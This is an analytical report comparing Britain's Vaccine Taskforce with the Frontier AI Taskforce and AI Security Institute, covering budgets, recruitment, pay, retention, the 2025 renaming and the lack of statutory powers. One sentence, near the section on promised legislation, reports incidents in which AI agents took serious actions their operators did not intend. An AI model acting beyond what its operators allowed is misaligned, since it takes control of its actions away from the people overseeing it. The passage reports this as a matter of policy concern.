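By 2026 the government was also spending money to support British AI companies, a job the AI taskforce had dropped in 2023. DSIT set up the Sovereign AI Unit for this purpose in November 2025, with up to £500 million, more than twice the Institute's allocation from the Spending Review. In August 2026 the unit's work expanded to include a competition for start-ups working on problems such as hospital waiting lists, announced in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

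The competition had the same budget as the whole AI taskforce had in April 2023, and its purpose was close to one of the taskforce's original jobs. In October the Chancellor added £60 million for direct investment in British AI companies. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) also listed £60 million for Sovereign AI to buy research and development.

This spending resembles the Vaccine Taskforce's more closely than the Institute's does. Officials choose among companies whose products may fail, and they use public money to help the promising ones grow. Keeping this budget separate protects the independence of the Institute's tests, but leaves the Institute without purchasing power.

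AI companies now also contribute to government-funded work. The October package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in model credits, which let it use their AI models without paying. HM Treasury called this "a vote of confidence" in Britain.

The credits probably cost the companies much less than £200 million to provide, and the laboratory is separate from the Institute, but their stated value is still higher than the government's £120 million increase for the Institute. In 2020 the government paid companies in advance to supply Britain with vaccines, whereas in 2026 two of the companies whose models it tests are offering to supply one of its laboratories for free. This gives the government a reason to stay on good terms with them.

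## Hiring specialists quickly

The civil service's pay bands and open competitions make it hard to hire scarce specialists quickly. The law requires a competition for most civil service jobs, which makes it harder for officials to give jobs to their friends. The winner may also have to pass security vetting before starting work.

AI companies hire much faster. Specialists in frontier AI normally go from application to first day in about a week, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. The companies also pay far more. The Institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000, about $195,000 by The Star's conversion, so a researcher who turned down $2 million from a company to work there would give up roughly 90% of the money.

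### Experts, contractors and officials in 2020

By December 2020 the Vaccine Taskforce had the equivalent of 201.7 full-time staff, 79.9 of them from outside the civil service, according to the National Audit Office. About 60% of the staff were therefore civil servants, although Bingham and her industry experts got most of the attention.

The taskforce found many of its outsiders by asking its industry advisers for introductions. It also used the government's standing agreements with consultancies to offer secondments and short placements to consultants who had worked in health. Bingham objected to officials handing whole tasks to management consultants, arguing that a civil service that always outsources its thinking never learns to do it. Secondments were different because the consultants worked inside the team, alongside people who knew the subject.

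Some of the taskforce's civil servants had built careers outside government. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Maddy McTernan, a lawyer, had come through the private sector, and that Ruth Todd, who managed the taskforce's programmes, had spent a long career there. Bingham praised the officials' contracting and project management, and agreed with counsel that the taskforce had not succeeded just because of its outside professionals.

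Hiring from industry brought conflicts of interest. By December 2020, 38 people on the taskforce, probably a little under a fifth of the staff, had registered at least one. BEIS's personnel department and the taskforce's programme office shared the register every week.

The Vaccine Taskforce had a big advantage in recruiting because everyone wanted the pandemic to end, and experts could help for a few months and then go back to their old jobs. Hogarth had to recruit people for a longer and less obvious emergency while companies were bidding for them.

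### The 2023 recruitment drive

Hogarth used the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress reports to advertise jobs. The first quoted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as saying of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth replied that this could not be true if society was to cope with the technology, and invited researchers to apply. He held up Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only frontier AI researcher, as an example, writing "We need more Nitarshans!" Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, had recruited Rajkumar that April.

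The taskforce also let people join without giving up their other jobs. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director while remaining an associate professor. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the Bletchley Park summit. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit they had founded, to design tests of AI's effects on society.

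Partnerships let the taskforce use experts it had not hired. Heidy Khlaaf, for example, worked on cybersecurity risks for the taskforce through her employer, the security firm Trail of Bits. She had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, an AI programming system, at OpenAI. The taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023.

The AI taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI; Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher; and the director of GCHQ. They did not do the daily work, but their involvement probably reassured researchers who doubted that a government team could be any good. Hogarth was hiring experts for the team at the same time, so his board, unlike Vallance's in 2020, did not substitute for them.

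The Frontier AI Taskforce said in its second report that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described two LinkedIn advertisements, for a senior research engineer and a senior software engineer. One asked for people who cared deeply about the long-term implications of their work.

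Hogarth knew that the companies attracted researchers with prestige and the chance to learn as well as money. A government team without powerful computers could offer little prestige or chance to learn. The taskforce therefore worked with No10 Data Science, the data team in the Prime Minister's office, to get its researchers the computing they needed to adapt models and study their inner workings. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol to set up the Isambard-AI supercomputer, but the first recruits could not use it because it had not yet been built.

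### Counting people and years

Hogarth promised to measure the team's growth by its combined years of experience in frontier AI. His reports and the Institute's later statements give these figures:

| Date | Researchers or technical staff | Combined experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | Not given | More than 50 years |
| October 2023 | Not given | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
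| May 2024 | More than 30 | Not given |
| June 2026 | More than 100 | Not given |

When Hogarth gave the October figure, he claimed that the taskforce had tripled its research "capacity" in seven weeks. The total had also tripled, from 50 years to 150, so he probably meant that same increase, not that the taskforce had three times as many staff.

One senior appointment could add ten years to the researchers' total experience, and Hogarth did not explain whether a part-time professor counted in full. If the February figures cover the same people, the researchers had an average of about seven years' experience.

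The team added 100 years of experience in the seven weeks before the summit but only 18 between November and January. Hogarth (2024) explained in *AI Safety Institute* that he had used the later period to consolidate the team. Two of its best-known members also stepped back. Krueger returned to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI's social harms whose arrival Hogarth had announced in October, moved to a looser collaboration.

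The Institute was then aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, by May it had more than 30 and had announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies it was recruiting from. That month the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the team "impressive and growing" and urged the next government to keep giving it the power to recruit, Research Professional News reported.

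Sources differ on the AI Security Institute's total size in 2026. *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advertisement the Institute published that spring, gives a figure of around 250 staff. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May, and in June the Institute put the total at about 200, more than 100 of them technical. The Star's figure probably covers only the technical staff. The gap between 200 and 250 may come from secondees or contractors, or from careless rounding. On these figures, the Institute has about as many people as the Vaccine Taskforce had at the end of 2020, or fewer if The Star was right.

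### Why Irving left industry

When Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023, one candidate told them they might get some good people but would probably never get someone like Geoffrey Irving. Irving is best known for debate, a proposed method for making very capable AI systems safe, in which two systems argue and a person judges between them. He had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the Institute in April 2024.

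In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for joining. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He believed people could solve many of the problems with enough time, but that competition pushed even well-meaning companies to put speed before caution. Governments could help companies coordinate, but they needed a clear view of the risks to do so.

His other reason was that he could make more difference at the Institute. Few researchers worked on safety, and very few senior ones worked on the technical questions governments needed to answer. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the Institute was the better choice.

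Irving also described a personal benefit. Safety work inside a company can speed up AI as well as make it safer. He thought this trade-off was often worth making but found it uncomfortable, and said it was "a personal relief to be doing work I'm confident is good overall".

The Institute published Irving's account to attract applicants, so it is hardly neutral, but it shows why "mission" could attract recruits. Irving's doubts were about working for a company, so a company would have struggled to offer him what he wanted, whatever the salary. This appeal works only on people who already worry about AI, which limits the number of possible recruits.

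### Permission to skip open competition

Idealistic applicants still had to get through civil service recruitment, and in 2024 the Institute raised this problem with the Civil Service Commission. The Commission can exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. Departments used these exemptions for 4,498 of 60,544 appointments in 2024–25, or about 7%, according to the Commission's annual report.

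Asking for an exemption for each hire would have been slow, so the Commission and the Institute tried out "class approvals". The Commission agreed in advance which kinds of job the Institute could fill and how it had to assess candidates, including several technical and behavioural interviews. Within those limits, the Institute could choose people without asking permission each time. The Commission started with a few posts, monitored the results and then raised the department's allowance. It has since offered the method to other organisations.

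Class approvals eased hiring roughly as BEIS's higher spending limit had eased spending in 2020. They are the clearest example of the AI body getting the "delegated authority" ministers had promised it in June 2023. But the recruitment regulator granted this authority, at the Institute's request, and too late for the first wave of hiring.

The Commission publishes the names of people hired this way at senior pay or rank. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 at the Institute, notified between April and October 2025. They included the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several engineers. Pay Band 2 is the level of a civil service director, so the engineers were probably listed because of their pay rather than any leadership role. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments.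 Everyone else on the list, at four departments, was on secondment.

The Commission gave no figure for how long the AI Security Institute now takes to hire someone. The Institute's *Careers* page describes a written application, a technical interview, a coding test to complete at home and between two and four interviews. These steps would be hard to fit into the one week that the AI industry expects, even before any security vetting. However, the Institute doesn't require candidates to describe their past work using the set formula that civil service interviewers often expect.

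### Two kinds of employee

The Institute gets around the pay bands by paying technical staff an ordinary civil service salary plus a separate allowance for scarce skills. At the top level, the basic salary has been £68,770 and the allowance £76,230, for a total of £145,000. Most technical offers have been between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution of 28.97% of the basic salary.

As a result, some engineers may earn more than their bosses. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a director at a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. Staff without technical skills earn ordinary civil service pay. Its *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* post, for example, paid between £40,415 and £48,620.

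The Institute can also hire people of nearly every nationality for many technical jobs. Other staff must meet the normal civil service requirements, which mainly admit British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and Europeans with settled status. American citizenship alone would not meet those requirements, but Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads an Institute team that tries to break through AI models' safeguards.

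Security vetting is harder to get around. Some technical posts require a security check, for which candidates normally need to have lived in Britain for at least two years. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the Institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that long and restrictive vetting can stop foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified meetings. So the Institute can hire an expert who has recently moved to Britain but may not be able to include them in discussions about biological weapons.

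Vetting also narrowed the search for someone to run recruitment. The Institute has its own team to seek out people at AI companies and startups who would not normally consider working in government. When it advertised for a temporary head of talent and operations in spring 2026, it refused to consider anyone without an active security clearance. Few people at startups have one, so the person in charge of recruiting from industry was likely to come from government.

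### How long people stay

The Institute's 15 senior-paid temporary appointments notified in 2025 will expire over about six months, starting in spring 2027. Unless the Institute extends them or finds the staff permanent posts, it could lose several team leaders in that time.

Little public evidence exists on how many of its staff leave or where they go, and the few known cases can't establish a turnover rate. Wallich moved to the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit that works on AI safety. Leung, whom the taskforce had recruited from OpenAI in October 2023, gave up her full-time posts after almost three years, according to the Cabinet Office. Clifford, who went to Anthropic, had been an advisory board member, not a researcher.

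There is some evidence that senior people stay. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page still listed Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director, more than two years after Hogarth announced them. Burnikell had been there since the 2023 taskforce.

High turnover would have some benefit. Some staff described their time at the Institute to The Star as a "tour of duty", and people who return to a company after two years take with them some understanding of what worries the government. But they also take their expertise, so Bingham's complaint about consultants applies to them too. The best way to limit that loss is to teach permanent officials while the experts are there. At the Institute, Wallich and a colleague developed a course on frontier AI that reached more than 400 civil servants.

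Rigid promotion rules make it harder to keep good people, according to Wallich. Overwork might have the same effect. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credited the Institute with drawing top technical talent into government on lower pay, but warned it not to overstretch its technical staff, whom they called its "most critical asset". For example, they did not want it to become a research funder, though it already gives out grants.

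### The new name and the new department

Kyle told MPs that the change of name in February 2025 reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. That July, UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the Institute was looking for experts on criminals who use AI. By then it had dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work, which annoyed Full Fact, a fact-checking charity.

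The change was smaller than the name suggested. The appointments notified in October 2025, eight months later, included a lead research engineer for societal impacts, so the Institute was still hiring people to study AI's effects on society as well as how criminals might use it.

The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 worried some peers. Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that a reorganisation like this would take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. He asked the government to make sure the Institute kept up its momentum.

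The AI Security Institute was still recruiting in August. Its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* promised applicants "direct lines to No. 10". One vacancy is weak evidence, and it can't show how many people decided not to apply. But moving closer to the Prime Minister may help an employer that relies on its influence to make up for its pay.

### Recruits from a small world

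An organisation that hires through contacts may end up with people who think alike. On a trip to California, Hogarth learned that AI researchers had been telling people in their networks to join the AI taskforce. By September 2023 it had recruited researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and three organisations devoted to AI safety. Some of its partners came from the same networks. Christiano, who sat on the advisory board, had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team was one of the taskforce's first partners.

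Class approvals could make it easier for people to hire their friends, which open competition exists partly to prevent. The civil service also uses name-blind recruitment, which hides applicants' names from the people who sift applications. Wallich argued that practices like this can make it harder to spot unusual technical talent. In a field with only a few hundred leading specialists, a name may be the quickest guide to someone's work, but it also lets the person hiring recognise applicants they have met.

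The Commission responded by requiring several interviews, monitoring the appointments and publishing the senior ones. These measures guard against favouritism but do less to prevent a shared outlook, since an excellent candidate can still hold the same views as everyone on the panel.

Baroness Harding had complained to Hogarth in 2023 that he was hiring from a single discipline. His later choices partly addressed this, as Summerfield is a neuroscientist and the Institute has also hired from the intelligence agencies. The Institute also won some support from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe, who complained of "wild speculations" in AI safety but hoped the Institute would supply hard data.

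People who have worked for AI companies, or hope to, might also be reluctant to embarrass them. The tests show little sign of this so far. The Star reported that the Institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, including models from Google and Anthropic. However, the Institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't check how hard it presses the companies.

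The government also has rules about the jobs that officials take when they leave. Hogarth said in 2023 that everyone appointed to the taskforce would be subject to them. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review that recommended modernising the rules for senior officials and special advisers. How strictly the rules apply to technical staff will matter more from 2027, when the first of the 15 two-year appointments end.

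## From temporary taskforce to standing institute

The Vaccine Taskforce could ask for unusual people and unusual rules partly because everyone expected it to be temporary. Bingham could leave her firm for six months but not six years, and the Treasury could relax a spending limit in an emergency without promising to do so permanently. But when such a body closes, its outside experts return to their own jobs, and its successors inherit its contracts and files but often not its knowledge or contacts. A permanent organisation can keep that knowledge and those contacts, though over time it may lose its exemptions from normal rules and come to work like the department around it.

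### The successor the Vaccine Taskforce wanted

Before Bingham left, she and Dix tried to prevent this loss. In December 2020 they wrote a set of proposals, the Vaccine Taskforce's *VTF Recommendations* (2025), which became public through the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Bingham told the inquiry that officials had not published the proposals at the time because doing so would have made them look like government policy.

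Bingham and Dix's main proposal was to replace the taskforce with a permanent National Vaccines Agency. It would be an executive agency of BEIS, with its own management and budget but legally part of the department. It would look after manufacturing, stockpiles, supply chains and clinical trials, support companies with promising new vaccines, and warn manufacturers about new diseases. It would also have an independent board and a chairman with industry experience, so the role of outside chair would have become permanent. They accepted that the taskforce's pace "will be difficult to replicate in peacetime".

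Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, asked Bingham how she would persuade a government that did not want to set up another body. Bingham replied that the UK Health Security Agency might be able to do the job if it could recruit the right people, but that the commercial skills would be lost. She thought officials on the clinical side wanted to avoid spending money or setting precedents, while those on the commercial side wanted to get on with the work. Bingham said the taskforce had succeeded because it was "slightly outside government", which had also caused friction.

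### How the Vaccine Taskforce closed

The government chose to divide the work instead. When the taskforce became a joint unit in August 2021, the health department became accountable for vaccine supply and international distribution, and BEIS kept the manufacturing programme. In June 2022 the Health Secretary announced that the core of the taskforce would join the UK Health Security Agency. The taskforce's staff would form part of a new directorate there, to preserve its "innovative approaches, skills and operating model" (Markson, 2022, *Vaccine Taskforce to become part of UK Health Security Agency*). The transfer took effect that October, which the UK government's *The Vaccine Taskforce* gives as the closing date. The Office for Life Sciences took over manufacturing.

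Buying vaccines therefore became a permanent function, but a different organisation was responsible for getting them made in Britain. The agency that Bingham and Dix proposed would have done both.

The UK Health Security Agency (2025), a successor to the taskforce, disputed that the taskforce's knowledge had been lost. It told the inquiry that it "now brings together expertise" from the taskforce and its other predecessors. Bingham had listened to the agency's witnesses and thought they described ordinary procurement, not strategic planning. She said manufacturers would help when Ian McCubbin, the taskforce's manufacturing expert, rang to ask a favour, because people in the industry knew and liked him. She did not think they would do the same for an agency official.

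Bingham was comparing the agency with a team she had picked herself, and only another pandemic would properly test either claim. But transferring staff can preserve only what those staff know. Bingham and Dix had both left well before October 2022, so the reorganisation could not transfer their contacts.

The taskforce's register of people willing to hear about vaccine trials, set up in July 2020, survived largely because Bingham was still paying attention. She had signed up herself, and in mid-2022 she received an email announcing that the register was closing and inviting her to join a new one. She complained to everyone she could. The register stayed open and became part of a larger one run by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, the main public funder of clinical studies. By January 2025 it had 542,000 people, and researchers could use it for trials of any treatment. The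 taskforce's programme of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease, did not continue.

### What became of the manufacturing plans

The Vaccine Taskforce invested more than £405 million in making vaccines in Britain, according to the UK government's official review. Some of this investment produced results quickly. Oxford Biomedica made the active ingredient for over 76 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and Wockhardt, in North Wales, put over 87 million doses into vials.

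The Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire did much worse. On 16 April 2020, the day before the taskforce's launch, officials told the Cabinet Secretary that Britain did not have enough capacity to make vaccines. In slides that counsel later showed at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), they asked for between £70 million and £93 million to finish the centre sooner. In May, BEIS announced £93 million to open the centre a year early, but by August that timetable had slipped. The government's review, updated in 2023, listed the centre among investments that had moved on to "longer-term resilience objectives". Dix was blunter in January 2025, when he described the project's failure to the inquiry. By then it had been abandoned, according to Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025).

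Dix also described a failed attempt to agree a deal for GlaxoSmithKline to make COVID-19 vaccines in Britain. Bingham said the government had chances to expand production at AstraZeneca's site in Liverpool and GlaxoSmithKline's in Barnard Castle, but neither discussion led to funding.

Much of the later investment went into messenger RNA, the technique behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. In 2022 the government agreed a long-term partnership with Moderna, which would open a research and manufacturing centre in Britain. It also gave £15.9 million to Croda, which makes an essential ingredient, and £10.65 million to an RNA centre in Darlington. Bingham complained that officials had come to treat messenger RNA as "all we ever need". In 2020 the taskforce had bought several types of vaccine in case one technique failed. Relying more on a proven technique was sensible for COVID-19, but nobody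 knows whether it will work against the next virus. If Bingham was right about officials, the government had within five years forgotten one of the taskforce's main lessons, which was to back several techniques at once.

This is the background to Bingham's verdict that the taskforce had met its third goal only "very modestly". She illustrated the leadership she thought was missing by comparing vaccines with defence. In defence, she said, Britain keeps experts who study future threats, rather than waiting for an invasion before setting up a taskforce to choose its weapons.

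The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025), which inherited BEIS's science work, gave the inquiry a more favourable account. It said the taskforce's long-term legacy had contributed to its success by making companies more certain about investing. But DSIT conceded that the pandemic had exposed "a diminished industrial base", and that Britain had been fortunate to find companies willing to build capacity. It pointed to a new £520 million manufacturing fund in the autumn 2024 Budget, which was more than the taskforce had spent on manufacturing before the government closed it two years earlier.

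Bingham and Dix acknowledged in their recommendations that keeping a sterile factory and its trained workers ready was not viable without constant demand for their products. A permanent agency would therefore still have had to find work for the factories between pandemics, but it could have made one group of people responsible for doing so.

### The inquiry's standing panel

Hallett's *Module 4 Report* (2026), published in April 2026, set out the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings on vaccines and treatments. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Use pharmacies earlier in future pandemics, says COVID-19 inquiry*, she recommended a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts, a smaller body than an agency, to oversee Britain's readiness to develop, buy and manufacture medicines in an emergency. In her statement for the inquiry, she also called for future plans to provide for specialist taskforces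 that the government could set up quickly. She said Britain had to maintain the capability it had before the pandemic and "must not allow it to wither".

Under this plan the expert panel would be permanent and the taskforce temporary. The panel could notice when a factory project was failing or when the government was relying on one type of vaccine, and its members would already know the industry when an emergency began. The panel would also make the next response depend less on luck. DSIT told the inquiry it was "a matter of chance" that Vallance, the Chief Scientific Adviser in 2020, had a background in medicine and the drug industry. The next holder of the post might be a physicist. But the panel would only oversee preparations, not run factories or sign contracts, so it would depend on ministers to act on its advice.

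Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, gave the government's first response on the day of publication. He attributed the speed of the vaccine programme to Britain's life sciences, its public health system and the dedication of health and care staff (Starmer, 2026).

The government's reaction to an earlier recommendation is not encouraging. In July 2024 the inquiry called for an independent statutory body to advise on preparing for civil emergencies. Hallett called this the most important of her first ten recommendations. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* shows that it included an interim version, which ministers could set up within a year without waiting for legislation. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that in January 2025 ministers agreed that independent strategic advice was essential but avoided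 committing to the body.

### Permanent, but without an Act

Sunak's government made the AI taskforce permanent in November 2023, little more than six months after announcing its £100 million in funding and before the taskforce had published any test results. A permanent body suited the work because companies keep releasing new AI models, and researchers who have tested the last one are better placed to test the next. The Vaccine Taskforce's main job, by contrast, was finished once the country had a secure supply of vaccines.

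Ministers promised that the Institute would be permanent, but no Act of Parliament set it up or lists its functions. It became a directorate of DSIT with no legal personality, so it cannot sign a contract or take a company to court in its own name. DSIT said in the founding paper that the Institute was "not a regulator" and that companies would share information with it voluntarily.

The AI body became permanent, as Bingham and Dix wanted for vaccines, but in a weaker legal form than they proposed. Their National Vaccines Agency would have been slightly more independent of ministers, as an executive agency with its own board.

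Because the Institute was set up without an Act, it could start work at once, and its founding paper left it free to adjust its activities as AI changed. But ministers can also adjust its activities. In February 2025 Kyle changed its name and part of its remit in a speech, and in July 2026 Burnham moved it to another department by announcement.

### The 2025 renaming

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias: "They are not politicians – nor should they be." He also argued that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it, so work on security would help the technology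 to spread. He called the change "the logical next step" in the government's press release, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

The Institute's founding paper had already put both safety and security in scope. It set out four priorities for testing: the misuse of AI, its effects on society, the strength of its safeguards, and the loss of human control. The table compares that plan with the remit Kyle described.

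| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Included | Included, with help from defence scientists |
| Weaknesses in AI models' safeguards | Included | Included |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Left to other DSIT programmes |
| Crime | Cybercrime included | New criminal misuse team, covering fraud and child sexual abuse |

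Bias was the clearest loss. Kyle (2025) told the Commons science committee that DSIT would address it through work such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI. Freedom of speech had not been one of the Institute's four priorities, so Kyle was mostly ruling out work it had not planned. But the founding paper did include disinformation and AI's effects on democracy, and both are hard to study without getting into disputes about speech.

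The main addition was a team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Kyle also told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly. He said the government could not discuss those results in public but would share them with allies.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected on different grounds. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, had worked with the 2023 taskforce. She welcomed the possibility that Britain's institute would investigate the use of frontier AI in defence, since such systems can be hacked and can leak the sensitive data used to train them. But she worried that a security body might examine them superficially and approve them before they were ready. She wanted tests that were "insulated from industry partnerships".

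That standard is hard for the Institute to meet. In the same Munich speech, Kyle said its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading AI companies, as it had been under the old name.

The government could fairly reply that the core work had continued. Three of the four original priorities survived, as did some research on the fourth. Kyle had kept the loss of human control, which he said would be catastrophic, in the remit. When the Institute published a report on its tests in December 2025, Narayan, the AI minister, said the Institute was working with developers to find and fix weaknesses before people used the systems widely, Computer Weekly reported.

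How ministers made the change is more worrying than the change itself. Kyle announced the new remit in Munich and wrote to the chair of the science committee ten days later. If an Act had listed bias among the Institute's functions, he would probably have needed Parliament's agreement to remove it. Without such an Act, a future minister could drop the work on loss of control in the same way.

### The promised legislation

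Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In government, it told the Commons science committee that it would soon consult on those rules and put the Institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

The two promises were separate. A statutory footing would prevent ministers from closing or changing the Institute on their own, but it would not necessarily let the Institute demand anything from a company. The government said it aimed to strengthen the Institute's voluntary work with developers. Even if ministers had fully kept their promise of a statutory footing, a company could still have refused to hand over a model.

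Ministers then gradually stopped talking about a bill. When an MP asked in March 2025 about giving the Institute regulatory powers, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for DSIT that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems. Asked in July whether the Institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, did not mention the Institute or a bill, and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". In October Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the House of Lords much the same answer when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions.

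Regulation at the point of use means, for example, that the medicines regulator would deal with AI that helps doctors diagnose patients. This makes sense for a product with one purpose, but works less well for a general model, which may be able to help with a cyberattack before anyone has built a product with it. Both ministers said only that "most" AI should be regulated this way, so they had not ruled out separate rules for frontier models, but they had stopped promising them.

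In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs in September about several incidents that summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had taken serious actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute had reported the incidents, though no law required the companies to do so.

In October Narayan went a little further, saying in a speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary," though he added that the government would not look to law alone. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the Institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until the government appointed inspectors, at first only four.

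The comparison supports his argument that a law needs experts to enforce it. The Institute has far more experts than the four inspectors of 1833, but it lacks their legal powers. They were enforcing an Act of Parliament and could enter a mill without the owner's consent, while the Institute still needs companies' permission for access.

On 18 November 2026 Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs stated that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI and identified ten gaps, including the lack of powers to obtain models, to make companies report incidents and to stop a dangerous release. Burnham's response to the Institute's letter at the end of the month did not include a bill. In early December 2026, more than two years after Labour's promise, the Institute still had neither a statutory footing nor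 legal powers over companies.

### Whether to give the Institute legal powers

In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the Institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. The path is delicate because the Institute depends for access on the companies it tests.

The case for legal powers starts from the possibility that cooperation will fail. Byrne's committee pointed out that voluntary arrangements do not guarantee that the Institute will see a model before release or learn about an incident, and do not settle what happens if the Institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* made the same point in August 2026 in response to people who thought the Institute already provided enough protection. The Institute can advise a company to reduce a risk, but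 it can do nothing more if the company declines.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, wants the Institute to become an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards. It argued that the government had already promised to make the Institute a statutory body. The government did promise that, but it was much less than ControlAI was asking for.

There are good reasons to hesitate. Companies may be more willing to show unreleased models to people who cannot block them. Kyle seemed to be reassuring them when he said in Munich that the Institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". If the same researchers could stop a release, a company's lawyers might advise it to answer their questions and volunteer nothing else. Byrne's committee wanted new laws, but it also said that voluntary cooperation had made the Institute's work possible and asked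 the government to protect that cooperation.

The science may also be too young for a regulator. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute accepted that Britain might eventually need one for frontier AI, but noted that safety standards and the understanding of risks were still at an early stage. A test written into law in 2024 could easily have been useless by 2026.

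The vaccine programme offers some evidence that companies will confide in people who have power over them. The medicines regulator could refuse to approve any vaccine, yet manufacturers sent it their trial data as soon as they had it. Bingham said that June Raine, its chief executive, had changed it from "a policeman to an air traffic controller". Companies cooperated because sharing data early got them a quicker decision, and they could not sell a vaccine without approval. An AI company does not need permission to release a model in Britain, so the Institute cannot offer it a faster route to approval. A legal requirement to get approval might therefore give companies a reason to cooperate as well as to be careful.

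Such a requirement would be harder to enforce for AI. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law, as Byrne's committee acknowledged. Britain could restrict what they sell to British customers, but a company might then release its model here later, or not at all. Once a developer has published a model openly, anyone in any country can copy it.

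The government could also give powers to someone other than the Institute. Byrne's committee thought that ministers, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. The Tony Blair Institute mentioned interim powers for secretaries of state while standards developed. The Institute could then keep testing models and advising on them, and a minister would have to take responsibility for stopping a release. An Act could secure the Institute's existence and give it a right of access to models without making it a regulator. Companies might still be wary of sharing more than the law required, but the Institute would no longer have to rely on their goodwill for access.

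## How far the design explains the results

Ministers copied the Vaccine Taskforce because they believed its design had worked. The vaccination programme itself succeeded. Britain started vaccinating before any other European country and gave about 132 million vaccinations in 2021, according to a statement by the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. One study she cited estimated that by March 2023 the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or over in England, and more than 25,000 lives in Scotland.

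Those figures measure the effect of the vaccines, not of the taskforce. Without the taskforce, Britain would still have bought vaccines, though probably later. The taskforce can take credit only for the effect of getting them earlier, which is much harder to estimate.

### Why the vaccine programme succeeded

In her April 2026 report on vaccines and treatments, Hallett listed six reasons for the success. One was the "excellent work" of the temporary taskforces, particularly the Vaccine Taskforce. The others were decades of earlier research, Britain's strength in science and clinical trials, its existing networks of experts, the government's willingness to pay for vaccines that might fail, and the medicines regulator's new way of authorising vaccines. She did not say how much each had contributed.

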